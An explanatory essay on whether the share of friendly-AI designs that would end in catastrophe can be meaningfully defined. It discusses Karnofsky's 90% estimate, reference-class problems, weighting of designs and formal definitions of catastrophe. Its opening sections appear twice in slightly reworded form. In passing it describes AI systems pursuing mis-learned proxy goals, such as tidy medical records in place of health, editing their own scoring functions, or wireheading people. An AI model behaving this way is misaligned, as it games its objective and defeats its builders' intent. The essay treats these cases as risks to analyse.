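# Can we say what proportion of friendly AI designs would lead to catastrophe?

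## What the question asks

Friendly AI is the project of building a powerful artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was an early book-length treatment, published by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concerns machines advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including machines far beyond human ability.

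Many people who take the project of building friendly AI seriously also believe that most attempts at it would end in catastrophe, with human extinction as the standard example. Nobody has built a machine that could remake the world against human resistance, so there are no cases to count, and the meaning of "most" needs explaining.

The question asks what share of powerful AI designs would lead to catastrophe if they all aimed at the same value specification, a fixed statement of what an agent should pursue. The specification might be a formula, a text, or a procedure for finding out what people want. Yudkowsky's quick summary of friendliness, which includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", would be a textual specification. He meant it to make sense to fellow humans, not to an early AI, and it leaves a great deal open. If many teams worked from the same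 specification independently, each would have to supply the rest, from how the agent forms beliefs to how it chooses between plans. A design is the complete agent that one team would end up with.

### Friendly as success, friendly as attempt

The word "friendly" has two meanings in this literature, and under one of them the proportion of friendly designs that lead to catastrophe is zero by definition. Yudkowsky used the term for a set of behaviours that a human would roughly call friendly, and he wrote that a perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk". In this sense, a machine that kills everyone was not friendly, however hard its builders tried to make it so. This answer is true, but it doesn't help anyone who is designing an AI.

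The question needs the other sense, in which "friendly" describes what the builders were trying to do. From here on, a friendly AI design is one whose builders aim it at a given value specification, whether or not they succeed. Participants in the early debates noticed that they lacked a word for this. In the LessWrong forum thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one commenter wrote of a "wannabe-FAI" and another of an "attempt towards FAI".

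The thread took its title from the best-known numerical claim on the subject, which shifts between the two senses. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) first set out the institute's view as he understood it. A "Friendly" utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, which the machine then tries to maximise) is one reasonably in harmony with what humans want, so a machine with such a function would change the world for the better. He then objected that any machine set to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. This contradicts his own definition if "Friendly" has the same meaning in both places, but the quotation marks and his next sentence, which refers to what the institute *believes*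 to be a friendly AI, indicate that he meant a function the institute only believes to be friendly.

### Karnofsky's 90 per cent

Karnofsky considered a scenario that favors the builders and still put the probability of an outcome essentially as bad as an unfriendly AI's above 90%. In the scenario, the institute has created a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. The institute has a formal argument that the machine's utility function is friendly, and it believes the argument is airtight. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The institute then switches the machine on and lets it reshape the world.

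He said he had no tight argument for this. He first offered a comparison with cryptography, borrowed from Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong. After cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure, someone may later find a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of "secure." Such mistakes still turn up after decades of work on how to do the proofs. Dai expected that proving an AI design friendly would be even harder, and that there would not be decades to practice.

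Karnofsky thought that this understated the danger. The utility function might fail to capture the values its programmers intended, or it might capture them perfectly and those values might be catastrophic. Even if the utility function was sound, the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that stayed hidden until the machine had greatly changed its surroundings. On the institute's own arguments, a small error in any of these would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe. His argument rested on what he called his overriding intuition, that complex plans usually fail when they have no feedback loops.

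The cryptography comparison supports the claim that expert-checked proofs sometimes fail, but it does not support 90% or any other figure, since neither he nor Dai counted how many published proofs had failed. His argument seems to rest mostly on the intuition about feedback, and a commenter in the thread made the obvious objection that nobody had proposed skipping tests. If teams can test a design and correct it, the scenario is a different one and deserves a different number. That objection is harder to sustain in Karnofsky's case of a machine with a flawed picture of the world, because by design the fault shows only after the machine has acted on a large scale, when it may be too late to correct anything.

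The main reply in the thread did not dispute Karnofsky's number. It conceded that friendliness is hard and that even the most dedicated team might get it wrong, but argued that not trying is even worse, because then an unfriendly AI is almost certain. This compares the share of catastrophes among attempts at friendly AI with the share among powerful AIs that nobody aimed at human values. If the first were 92% and the second 99.9% (invented figures), Karnofsky and his critic would both be right. To get from his number to advice, Karnofsky needed a further option. He favoured "tool" AI, software that works out plans and shows them to a person to consider, as Google Maps does with routes, but does not carry them out. The reply noted this, and said that the dispute over his first objection therefore depended on his second, which was about tools.

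Not everyone accepted that trying must beat not trying. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft essay posted on LessWrong, argued that machines which narrowly miss being friendly could be worse than machines whose builders never attempted it. One of its examples is an AI that truly loves mankind, concludes by a chain of reasoning too long for any human to follow that mankind should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that makes people blissfully happy until they die. A machine indifferent to people, on this view, might at least leave them alone. The essay likens the region around a friendly design to a minefield, and it adds a reminder from geometry: in a space of many dimensions, a ball fills only a vanishing fraction of the cube around it. (In two dimensions the circle takes up about 79% of the square; in ten, the ball takes up about a quarter of one per cent of the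 cube.)

This works as an argument about the odds only if designs are spread evenly through the cube and builders choose among them at random, which they do not. The point about near misses holds without the geometry, though, and it shows that a single percentage can hide important differences, since "catastrophe" covers both quick extinction and something worse than extinction. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a discussion between MIRI staff and outside critics, Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, treated the matter as an open research question. He said he wanted to know how the really bad AIs are distributed around the friendly ones in the space of possible minds. He expected to find out only by trying to build the systems, not through philosophy.

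### What the other numbers are fractions of

Many people have put figures on the prospects of friendly AI, usually in passing. In one LessWrong thread about the odds of success, the figures ran from about 1% to 75%, excluding a flat zero and a joking 100%. I doubt that everyone was estimating the same quantity, so the wide range may not reflect an equally wide disagreement.

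## What the question asks

Friendly AI is the project of building a powerful artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was an early book-length treatment, published by the non-profit Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book covers machines that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including machines far beyond human ability.

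Many people who take friendly AI seriously also believe that most attempts to build it would end in catastrophe, with human extinction as the standard example. Nobody has yet built a machine that could remake the world against human resistance, so there are no cases to count, and the meaning of "most" needs explaining.

The question is what share of AI designs would lead to catastrophe if they all aimed at the same value specification, a fixed statement of what the agent should pursue. The specification might be a formula, a text, or a procedure for finding out what people want. Yudkowsky's quick summary of friendliness, which includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", would be a textual specification. It leaves a great deal open, and he meant it to make sense to fellow humans, not to an early AI. If many teams independently built powerful agents to the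 same specification, each team would have to supply the rest, from how the agent forms beliefs to how it chooses between plans. Each complete agent would be one design.

### Friendly as success, friendly as attempt

The word "friendly" has two meanings in this literature, and under one of them the proportion of friendly designs that lead to catastrophe is zero by definition. Yudkowsky used the term for a set of behaviours that a human would roughly call friendly, and he wrote that a perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk". In this sense, a machine that kills everyone was not friendly, however hard its builders tried to make it so. This is true, but it doesn't help builders estimate how likely their attempt is to end in catastrophe.

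The question requires the other sense of "friendly", which describes what the builders were trying to do. From here on, a friendly AI design is one whose builders intend it to meet a given value specification, whether or not it does. Participants in the early debates lacked a word for this. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote of a "wannabe-FAI" and another of an "attempt towards FAI".

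The thread took its title from a much-discussed numerical claim that shifts between the two senses. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) first set out the institute's view as he understood it. On that view, a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, which the machine then tries to maximise, and a "Friendly" one is reasonably in harmony with what humans want, so a machine with such a function would change the world for the better. He then objected that any machine set to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous, which contradicts the definition he had just given. The quotation marks and his next sentence, which refers to what the institute *believes* to be a friendly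 AI, resolve the contradiction by indicating that he meant a function the institute believes to be Friendly.

### Karnofsky's 90 per cent

Karnofsky's estimate assumes conditions that favor the builders. The institute has created a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, and it has a formal argument, which it believes is airtight, that the machine's utility function is friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The institute then turns the machine on and lets it reshape the world. He gave a probability of over 90% that the outcome would be essentially as bad as that of an unfriendly AI.

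He said he had no tight argument for this. He first offered a comparison with cryptography, taken from a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai. Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure, and later someone finds a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of "secure". Such mistakes still turn up after decades of work on how to do the proofs. Dai expected that proving an AI design is friendly would be even harder, without decades to practice.

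Karnofsky thought that this understated the danger. The formula might not capture the values its programmers had in mind, or it might capture them perfectly and those values might prove catastrophic. Even if the utility function was sound, the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that stayed hidden until the machine had greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own arguments, a small error in any of these places would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's view rested on what he called his overriding intuition, that complex plans without feedback loops usually fail.

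The cryptography comparison supports the claim that expert-checked proofs sometimes fail, but it doesn't support 90% or any other figure, since neither Karnofsky nor Dai counted how many proofs had failed. Karnofsky's estimate seems to rest mostly on the intuition about feedback. A commenter in the thread made the obvious objection that nobody had said not to test. If teams can test their work and correct it, the scenario is different and needs a different estimate. The objection is harder to apply to Karnofsky's example of a machine with a flawed picture of the world, because the flaw shows only after the machine has acted on a large scale, when it may be too late to correct anything.

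In the main reply in the thread, Karnofsky's critic did not dispute his number. The critic conceded that friendliness is hard and that even the most dedicated team might get it wrong, but argued that not trying is even worse, because then an unfriendly AI is almost certain. This argument compares the share of catastrophes among attempts at friendly AI with the share among powerful AIs that nobody aimed at human values. If the first were 92% and the second 99.9% (invented figures), Karnofsky and his critic would both be right. To get from his number to advice, Karnofsky needed a further option, and he favoured "tool" AI, software that works out plans and displays them for a person to consider, as Google Maps does with routes, and leaves the acting to people. The critic concluded that Karnofsky's first objection only moved the dispute to his second, which was about tools.

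Not everyone accepted that trying must beat not trying. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft essay posted on LessWrong, argued that machines which narrowly miss being friendly could be worse than machines whose builders never attempted it. One of its examples is an AI that truly loves mankind, concludes by a chain of reasoning too long for any human to follow that mankind should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that makes people blissfully happy until they die. A machine with no special interest in people might at least leave them alone. The essay likens the region around a friendly design to a minefield, and it adds a reminder from geometry: in a space of many dimensions, a ball fills only a vanishing fraction of the cube around it. (In two dimensions the circle takes up about 79% of the square; in ten, the ball takes up about a quarter of one per cent of the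 cube.)

The geometric argument about the odds works only if designs are spread evenly through the cube, and builders do not choose designs at random. The point about near misses holds without the geometry, and it shows that a single percentage hides a distinction, since "catastrophe" covers both quick extinction and fates worse than extinction. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, treated the matter as an open research question. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a discussion between MIRI staff and outside critics, he wanted to know how AIs that would bring about fates worse than extinction are distributed around the friendly ones in the space of possible minds. He expected to learn this by trying to build the systems rather than through armchair philosophy.

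### What the other numbers are fractions of

Plenty of people have put figures on the prospects of friendly AI, usually in passing. In one LessWrong thread about the odds of success, the figures ran from about 1% to 75%, leaving out a flat zero and a joking 100%, but the commenters were answering different questions. The 75% was conditional on somebody developing smarter-than-human AI at all. Someone who gave less than 10% pointed out that AI was advancing fast and that MIRI had no code to experiment with, which is a judgement about one organisation in a race. Another commenter, who estimated 25%, wanted to define such a probability as the share of runs of the best available world model that give the outcome in question, but admitted to having reached the figure more or less by gut feeling.

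The discussion in another thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, was similar. Someone at MIRI replied that success most obviously meant constructing a friendly AI. A sceptical commenter thought the odds of that were low, but gave "More than 10%, definitely. Maybe 50%?" as the probability that MIRI would turn out to have been valuable, given that the future goes well. That estimate covers only the good futures, so it could be right even if there were hardly any of them. When the commenter asked why anyone should think the odds of success were not low, the answer from MIRI was that the impossible sometimes gets done, and that the writer did not know how to estimate the probability of that.

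Karnofsky's figure is narrower than any of these. It covers one team in one scenario, after a hundred experts have reviewed the argument. Such a review removes designs with errors that experts can see, so the share of catastrophes among the remaining designs could be far lower than among everything that teams might propose. But if the fatal errors are the ones that experts miss, the share could be barely lower.

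### The four parts of a proportion

Turning such a figure into a proportion requires four things. The first is a population of designs, such as every program that could run, the ones that competent teams might write, or the ones that get past the hundred experts. The second is a test for whether a design leads to catastrophe. The third is a weighting, which mathematicians call a probability measure, that gives each design or set of designs a share of a total of 1. The fourth is an account of what kind of fact the resulting number represents.

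Changing how the designs are weighted can change the proportion a lot, even when everyone agrees on which designs lead to catastrophe. Suppose there are five designs, A to E, and only D and E lead to catastrophe. The proportion is the sum of the weights on D and E.

| Weighting | A, B and C (each) | D and E (each) | Proportion leading to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every design counts equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 40% |
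| Builders seldom choose D or E | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Builders usually choose D or E | about 0.033 | 0.45 | 90% |

The designs and what each would do are the same in all three rows. Two people could agree on every detail of all five machines while one says "40% of designs are catastrophic" and the other says "90% of attempts would be". The lower two rows depend on the building process, meaning everything that decides which design results: the team, its methods, its data and chance.

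The proportion also depends on the test for catastrophe. Two decades after his talk of zero risk, Yudkowsky set a much lower bar in *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Suppose that design C has a 30% chance of killing that many. C passes his test, so the figures in the table stay the same. Under a stricter test that allows only a 1% chance, C counts as catastrophic along with D and E, so the equal count rises from 40% to 60% and the figure in the second row from 10% to 40%.

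A figure such as "10%" could be a frequency, a chance or a credence. A frequency is the share of actual or imagined cases in which something happens. A chance is a probability that belongs to a physical process, whatever anyone believes about it. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Each has its own difficulties when nobody can run the cases.

They also differ in ordinary use. An observer might not know whether the builders are the careful ones in the second row or the reckless ones in the third, and might think the two equally likely. Her credence in catastrophe would then be 50%, the average of 10% and 90%. That is a good summary of what she knows, but neither building process has a 50% chance of producing a catastrophic design.

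In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky made a similar distinction. He said that after a thousand truly independent and identical draws from a barrel, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1000 chance of failure. He would not trust a superintelligence on the same grounds, because running it in the real world after testing it in simulation is not a second draw from the same barrel. He was also suspicious of intermediate probabilities, because he thought a team that knew enough to give a superintelligence a 90% chance of working could almost certainly raise that to 99.99999% with slightly more effort. If he is right, a figure such as 50% is unlikely to describe any one competent project, though it might still describe a mixture of projects or an onlooker's uncertainty.

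### When a proportion means something

As the table shows, producing a number is easy. For "most friendly AI designs would lead to catastrophe" to be a meaningful claim, the proportion behind it should pass three tests.

Once someone has stated the population of designs, the test for catastrophe, the weighting and the reading, the proportion should have one definite value, even if nobody can work it out. Saying only "most designs" doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves those parts unstated and different ways of filling them in give different answers.

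The value should also not rest on an arbitrary choice, so there should be a reason to pick one row of the table over the others. Having a definite value is not such a reason, because all three rows have one. A row could be picked because it uses the odds with which the teams would in fact choose. The number of items that happened to be on someone's list is a weak reason.

Finally, the proportion should be something a person can act on, and the most useful figure depends on who that person is. A regulator might want the share of catastrophes across all the teams likely to try, while a team about to switch on its own machine needs the odds for that machine. For a donor, the level may matter less than how far extra work would shift it. One participant in the *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* thread pointed out that, with annual world output at about 80 trillion dollars,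 a 10% chance of averting such a catastrophe would be worth trillions, so a charity could deserve its funding with a far smaller effect. Karnofsky's 90% and the reply to it also belong under this test. A high failure rate is a reason to stop trying only if some alternative fails less often.

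## Which designs belong to the population

The widest candidate population is every possible mind. Yudkowsky wrote about the "design space of minds-in-general" in a June 2008 post, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reposted for discussion. *Mind design space is wide*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains ideas about AI alignment, describes the same space. All the humans who have ever lived make up a single tiny dot in it, and "artificial intelligence" means everything outside that dot. A billion yes-or-no design choices would give 2 to the power of a billion distinct minds.

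The size of the space of possible minds is a reason to avoid claims about what all AIs will do, since one exception refutes such a claim. It has much less bearing on claims about most AIs, because the space would be just as large whether half of those minds were catastrophic or one in a trillion. Arbital accordingly allows claims about what most designs would do.

Yampolskiy (2014) defines this population in *The Universe of Minds*. He counts a program as a mind if it would show intelligence when given a body, either a robot or a figure in a simulated world. Every program is a string of binary digits, so the minds can be numbered in an infinite list. Minds designed by human engineers take up only a tiny region of the space of possible minds.

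That last point is the basis of the usual objection to reasoning about all minds. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that a mind picked at random from mind space has effectively no chance of being friendly. *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's reply that "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it in a caring way. A LessWrong commenter made the same objection, arguing that someone who writes a routine to sort numbers numerically is not equally likely to end up with one that sorts them phonetically.

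One reply to this objection comes from another LessWrong exchange, where a commenter who had talked of random minds said he meant random among the possible minds that humans build. That answers the objection, but the claim can then no longer rest on the size of mind space and needs new evidence. The commenter offered the general difficulty of getting computers to do what people want. His critic granted that software has bugs, but asked why they would be so severe, and go unnoticed for so long, that catastrophe would follow more than 99% of the time despite every safeguard. Neither of them had data on how often it would.

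### Narrower populations

One option for narrowing the population is to fix the value specification and count every program that pursues it, no matter who wrote the program. This still includes programs far too long for any team to write. It also excludes every case in which the builders meant to install the specification but installed something else, and those cases are a large part of what people fear.

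Another option is to count only the designs that people sincerely trying to meet the specification could build. A commenter under MinibearRex's post pointed out that a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a finite set of AIs in the near term, though these might be scattered over a large region of the design space. But "could" is too broad, because a sincere team that made enough typing errors could produce almost any program. Either the population has to exclude far-fetched designs, or the weighting has to give them a tiny share.

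We also need a rule for designs that don't work. Suppose that 1,000 teams try to build a friendly AI, 900 of them end up with a machine that does almost nothing, and 90 of the other 100 machines are catastrophic. The proportion is 9% of all attempts and 90% of the machines that work. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* excludes failed designs in passing, saying that nearly every deficiency in friendliness looks horrific, apart from those that break the AI. We exclude them too because the question here is about powerful agents, but anyone comparing two people's figures should check whether both exclude them.

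The narrowest useful population contains the designs that a single team produces with one method and one body of data, so that the results differ only by chance. For example, a laboratory might train the same network many times and change only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Even then, the failure rate can depend on whether the designs are counted before or after testing and repair. One LessWrong commenter remarked that we can learn little about real software from a program chosen at random, because intelligent people select the programs that get used. Another replied that most programs do crash, but users seldom see it because programmers test and repair them first. The two were talking about different populations, programs as shipped and programs as first written. The second commenter added that debugging would be a lot harder with an AI that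 modifies itself. If so, such AIs might fail about as often when released as when first built.

### One machine in many classes

A machine that somebody is about to switch on belongs to several of these populations at once, and the proportion of designs that lead to catastrophe may differ between them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which population to use the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, both statistics apply to him, and one is a reason to go while the other is a reason to stay away.

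Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Smith that would be consumptive Englishmen, though Venn's example gives no figures for them. The rule becomes hard to apply sooner with a new kind of AI, because the narrow classes have no track record. Narrowing the class as far as possible leaves a single member, so the frequency of catastrophe is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the machine has run.

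Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects versions of the other main interpretations of probability as well as frequentism. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. There is then a probability of catastrophe given that a sincere team built the machine, and another given that it also passed review, but no unconditional probability of catastrophe. This removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't settle which condition to use when deciding whether to switch the machine on, as Hájek concedes. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help much either, because the real difficulty, according to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), is to understand which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

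*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer makes many predictions, but a civilisation about to switch on its first world-changing machine faces an individual case.

How far the choice of class can move a number is clear from Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, who collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that outdoes people across the board. For each class he gathered several estimates and took a weighted average. These are his figures for a fifty-year period:

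| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Weighted average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 | 6.69% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 3.94% | 6.33% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 | 2.29% | 58.5% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 | 0.0718% | 0.104% |
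| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.00539% | 0.056% |

The averages for new species and for known threats differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Even within one row, the figure depends heavily on which class of species Freitas-Groff uses. About half of all megafauna species (the very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. From those same extinctions, he gets 50% if the class is humans alone, 6.25% if it is the eight species of great ape, and 0.11% if it is the roughly 450 species of primate. He divides by eight for the great apes because he knows of no other ape that caused extinctions.

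Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side picks its favourite class. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not damning. He says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high figure. The more weight they give to the human effect on other animals, the more worrying AI looks. That seems fair, but his final range for human extinction from AGI by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and he describes the work as rough and full of judgement calls. Also, none of his classes consists of attempts at friendly AI. He notes that the figures from animal species could be too high for AGI because humans may get to design it, and a proportion of friendly designs would have to take that design effort into account.

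### What can vary once the specification is fixed

Suppose the specification is a formula that scores every possible outcome, and every agent in the population chooses the plan with the highest expected score. If the agents also have accurate beliefs and start in the same situation with the same powers, they will all choose the same plan, regardless of who built them or what hardware they run on. The proportion that leads to catastrophe is then either 1 or 0, depending on whether that plan is catastrophic. The exception is when two plans tie for the highest score and only one is catastrophic, because agents may then choose differently.

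So anyone who fixes the specification and still gives a figure like 90% must assume the agents differ in some way. How they can differ depends on what is fixed. Karnofsky worried that a formula might fail to capture its programmers' values. If the formula is the specification, every design shares any such fault. But if the specification is a text from which each team derives its own formula, some teams may get it right and others wrong.

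A text can be interpreted in different ways even when everyone means well. *The AI design space near the FAI* describes an agent that sets out to satisfy people's desires, notices that the two hemispheres of a brain want slightly different things, and cuts the brain apart to please both. Another agent concludes that everybody really wants wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, and gives it to everyone. An agent given the same sentence would do neither if it treated each person as a whole and asked first.

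Teams can also agree on the reading and make different mistakes in carrying it out. A commenter on that essay listed coding errors, small conceptual errors that are harder to catch, and bad last-minute decisions under stress. A chess program, to use the essay's example, chooses moves with a function that scores positions. According to the essay, the program will break itself if "edit the scoring function" is added to the legal moves. Whether it does presumably depends on which version of the function scores the result of an edit. A program that uses the edited version can give itself any score, while one that uses the old version gains nothing by editing. Both start with the same scoring function, so a specification consisting only of that function would not distinguish them.

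When builders train an agent instead of writing out its goal, the agent may learn a different goal from the one they intended. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, a neural network was trained to tell two types of tank apart in photographs. The photographers had taken the pictures of each type at a different time of day, and the network learned to recognise the time of day. Another network trained on the same pictures might have learned to recognise the shape of the turret.

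That leaves beliefs and the decision rule, the agent's method of choosing between plans. Suppose an agent must choose between a cautious plan that is certain to score 60 and a bold plan that has a 90% chance of scoring 100 and a 10% chance of killing everyone, which scores 0. An agent that maximises the expected score picks the bold plan, because its expected score is 90. An agent that looks only at the worst case picks the cautious one. An agent that maximises the expected score but wrongly believes the bold plan has only a 50% chance of success expects it to score 50, so it also picks the cautious plan, and here its mistaken belief makes it safer.

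The essay's author also worries that a machine might draw stranger beliefs from physics, and mentions "quantum suicide". On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. A person who follows quantum-suicide reasoning disregards the branches in which she dies. If the 10% risk came from a quantum event, an agent that reasoned this way on behalf of humanity would value the bold plan at the full 100.

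### Whose aim counts

An AI design counts as friendly because of what its builders intend. Defining friendliness by the agent's own goal would give a different population. For example, a sincere team might train an agent to keep people healthy, but the agent might learn to keep their medical records looking good instead. The second definition would exclude this agent and any other whose training or code gave it a goal its builders didn't intend. The remaining agents would differ mainly in their beliefs and decision rules, and if those are good, the proportion moves back towards 0 or 1.

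Defining the population by the builders' intention keeps the medical-records machine in it. Oddly, though, if two teams produced identical programs, one sincerely trying to meet the specification and the other interested only in revenue, only the sincere team's program would count. The population therefore consists of programs together with their histories, which is not how Yampolskiy's list works. The definition also needs a test of sincerity, since a firm can publish a statement of human values and train for something else. One workable test is whether the team would change the design if it noticed a departure from the specification.

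### When two programs are one design

Yampolskiy proved that there are infinitely many minds. If a mind's favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N + 1 is, in his view, a new mind because it differs in one piece of knowledge, and this step can be repeated forever. Adding a delay after every computational step also gives infinitely many minds, since the delay can be one nanosecond, two nanoseconds, and so on.

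Counting trivial variants as separate designs is harmless in a proof that there are infinitely many minds, but it can badly distort a proportion. In the earlier example of five designs, A to E, only D and E are catastrophic, so counting each design equally gives 40%. Adding 95 copies of D that differ only in their favourite number raises the figure to 97%. Adding 95 such copies of A instead lowers it to 2%, though we have learned nothing about AI in either case.

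The obvious fix is to count programs with identical behaviour once. Rice's theorem makes this hard because it shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as always giving the same output as a specified program. The proportion could still have a definite value that nobody can compute. Yampolskiy met a similar obstacle in deciding which programs are minds, and suggested an arbitrary time limit on the check.

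Defining "identical" is harder. A program with a one-nanosecond delay between steps and one that waits a year eventually give the same answers, but people would have time to unplug the slow one. The minds with different favourite numbers behave differently only if somebody asks. Ignoring differences that never affect what happens seems sensible, and would count those minds as one design. But merging all designs that lead to the same kind of outcome would leave only two, one catastrophic and one not, and counting them equally would give 50% whatever the facts about AI.

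Duplicates distort the proportion much less when designs are weighted by how likely they are to be built. If a team has a 3% chance of producing one version of D and a 2% chance of producing another, D's share is 5% whether the two versions are listed together or separately. A version that nobody would build adds nothing to that share.

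## What it takes for a design to lead to catastrophe

Even after each design has been given a weight, we still have to determine which designs would lead to catastrophe, and we can't do that from the design alone. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a civilisation-scale catastrophe requires both a mechanism that can do that much damage and a failure of the safeguards meant to prevent or contain it. An AI with the wrong goals may lack the permissions it would need to cause a catastrophe, or its owners may never deploy it.

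A toy example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much the surroundings matter. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls the two switches. People most want both trains to go straight on, which they score at 0.9. If one train turns, they score the outcome at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which one turns. If both turn, the trains crash, and people score that at 0. The agent scores the outcomes the same way, except that it gives the crash a 1.

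How often the trains crash depends on how powerful the agent is. In one simple model of optimisation that Cross and colleagues use, if all outcomes start out equally likely, an outcome's probability is proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the agent's power. The probability of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. If a mechanical lock stops both switches from turning at once, a powerful agent with the same scores will send both trains straight on, which is what people wanted.

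Cross and colleagues call an agent's scoring rule catastrophic to a level η if human value ends up at or below η as power grows without bound, for every kind of optimiser and every starting point. This gives each rule a yes-or-no label. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, any test of the agent's values that tolerates any error at all will pass some catastrophic rule. As they point out, this shows only that such rules exist. Calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the rules that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

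People's reactions are part of the surroundings too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "misaligned" only for world-transforming systems whose deployment humanity could not survive, and has a separate category for systems that lead to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. A design in the second category might kill everyone if the government is slow to react, but no one if it is alert. So each design has some risk of catastrophe, rather than being simply catastrophic or safe, and that risk has a definite value only once someone specifies the surroundings or how likely each set of surroundings is.

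### Average risk and the share of risky designs

Two different populations of designs can have the same average risk. In population A, half the designs always end in catastrophe and the other half never do. In population B, every design ends in catastrophe half the time.

| Population | Average risk | Share of designs with a risk above 40% | Share of designs with a risk above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
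| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 40% to 60% changes the share in B but not in A. A stricter test also changed the share in the earlier example with design C.

A and B are equally dangerous for a person who picks one design at random and runs it once, because only the average risk matters. If she runs the same design twice, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 50% in A but rises to 75% in B. In A, a design that passes one fully realistic trial is always safe, so a team could use the trial to discard all the bad designs. The trial wouldn't help the team choose between designs in B, because they are all equally risky, and the team would have to invent a better one.

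### How bad a catastrophe has to be

To define a risk of catastrophe, we also need to distinguish catastrophes from ordinary failures. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do this with two reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They consider a designer who may deploy an agent in some environment, and who values each course of events by the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

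The baseline value, V∅, is the value the designer can expect if she deploys no agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but the harm may be as small as a robot knocking over a vase. The definition of catastrophe therefore also uses the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest program can describe.

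They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells. A short program that filled every cell at random from 440 types of block would destroy the city. The result would still be far better than the worst possible one, which might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings if the player had a phobia of spiders.

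A performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a degree η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅.

At η = 0, any outcome no better than leaving the agent switched off counts as a catastrophe, including the broken vase. At η = 1, an outcome counts only if the agent has wiped out the whole advantage of the baseline value, V∅, over the orthogonal value, V⊥. The definition makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases.

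They calculate both values for a small world, a 48-by-48 grid with one square that people want to be near and one they want to avoid. The orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. A performance is therefore at least half-catastrophic (η = 0.5) if it is 3.9 or less.

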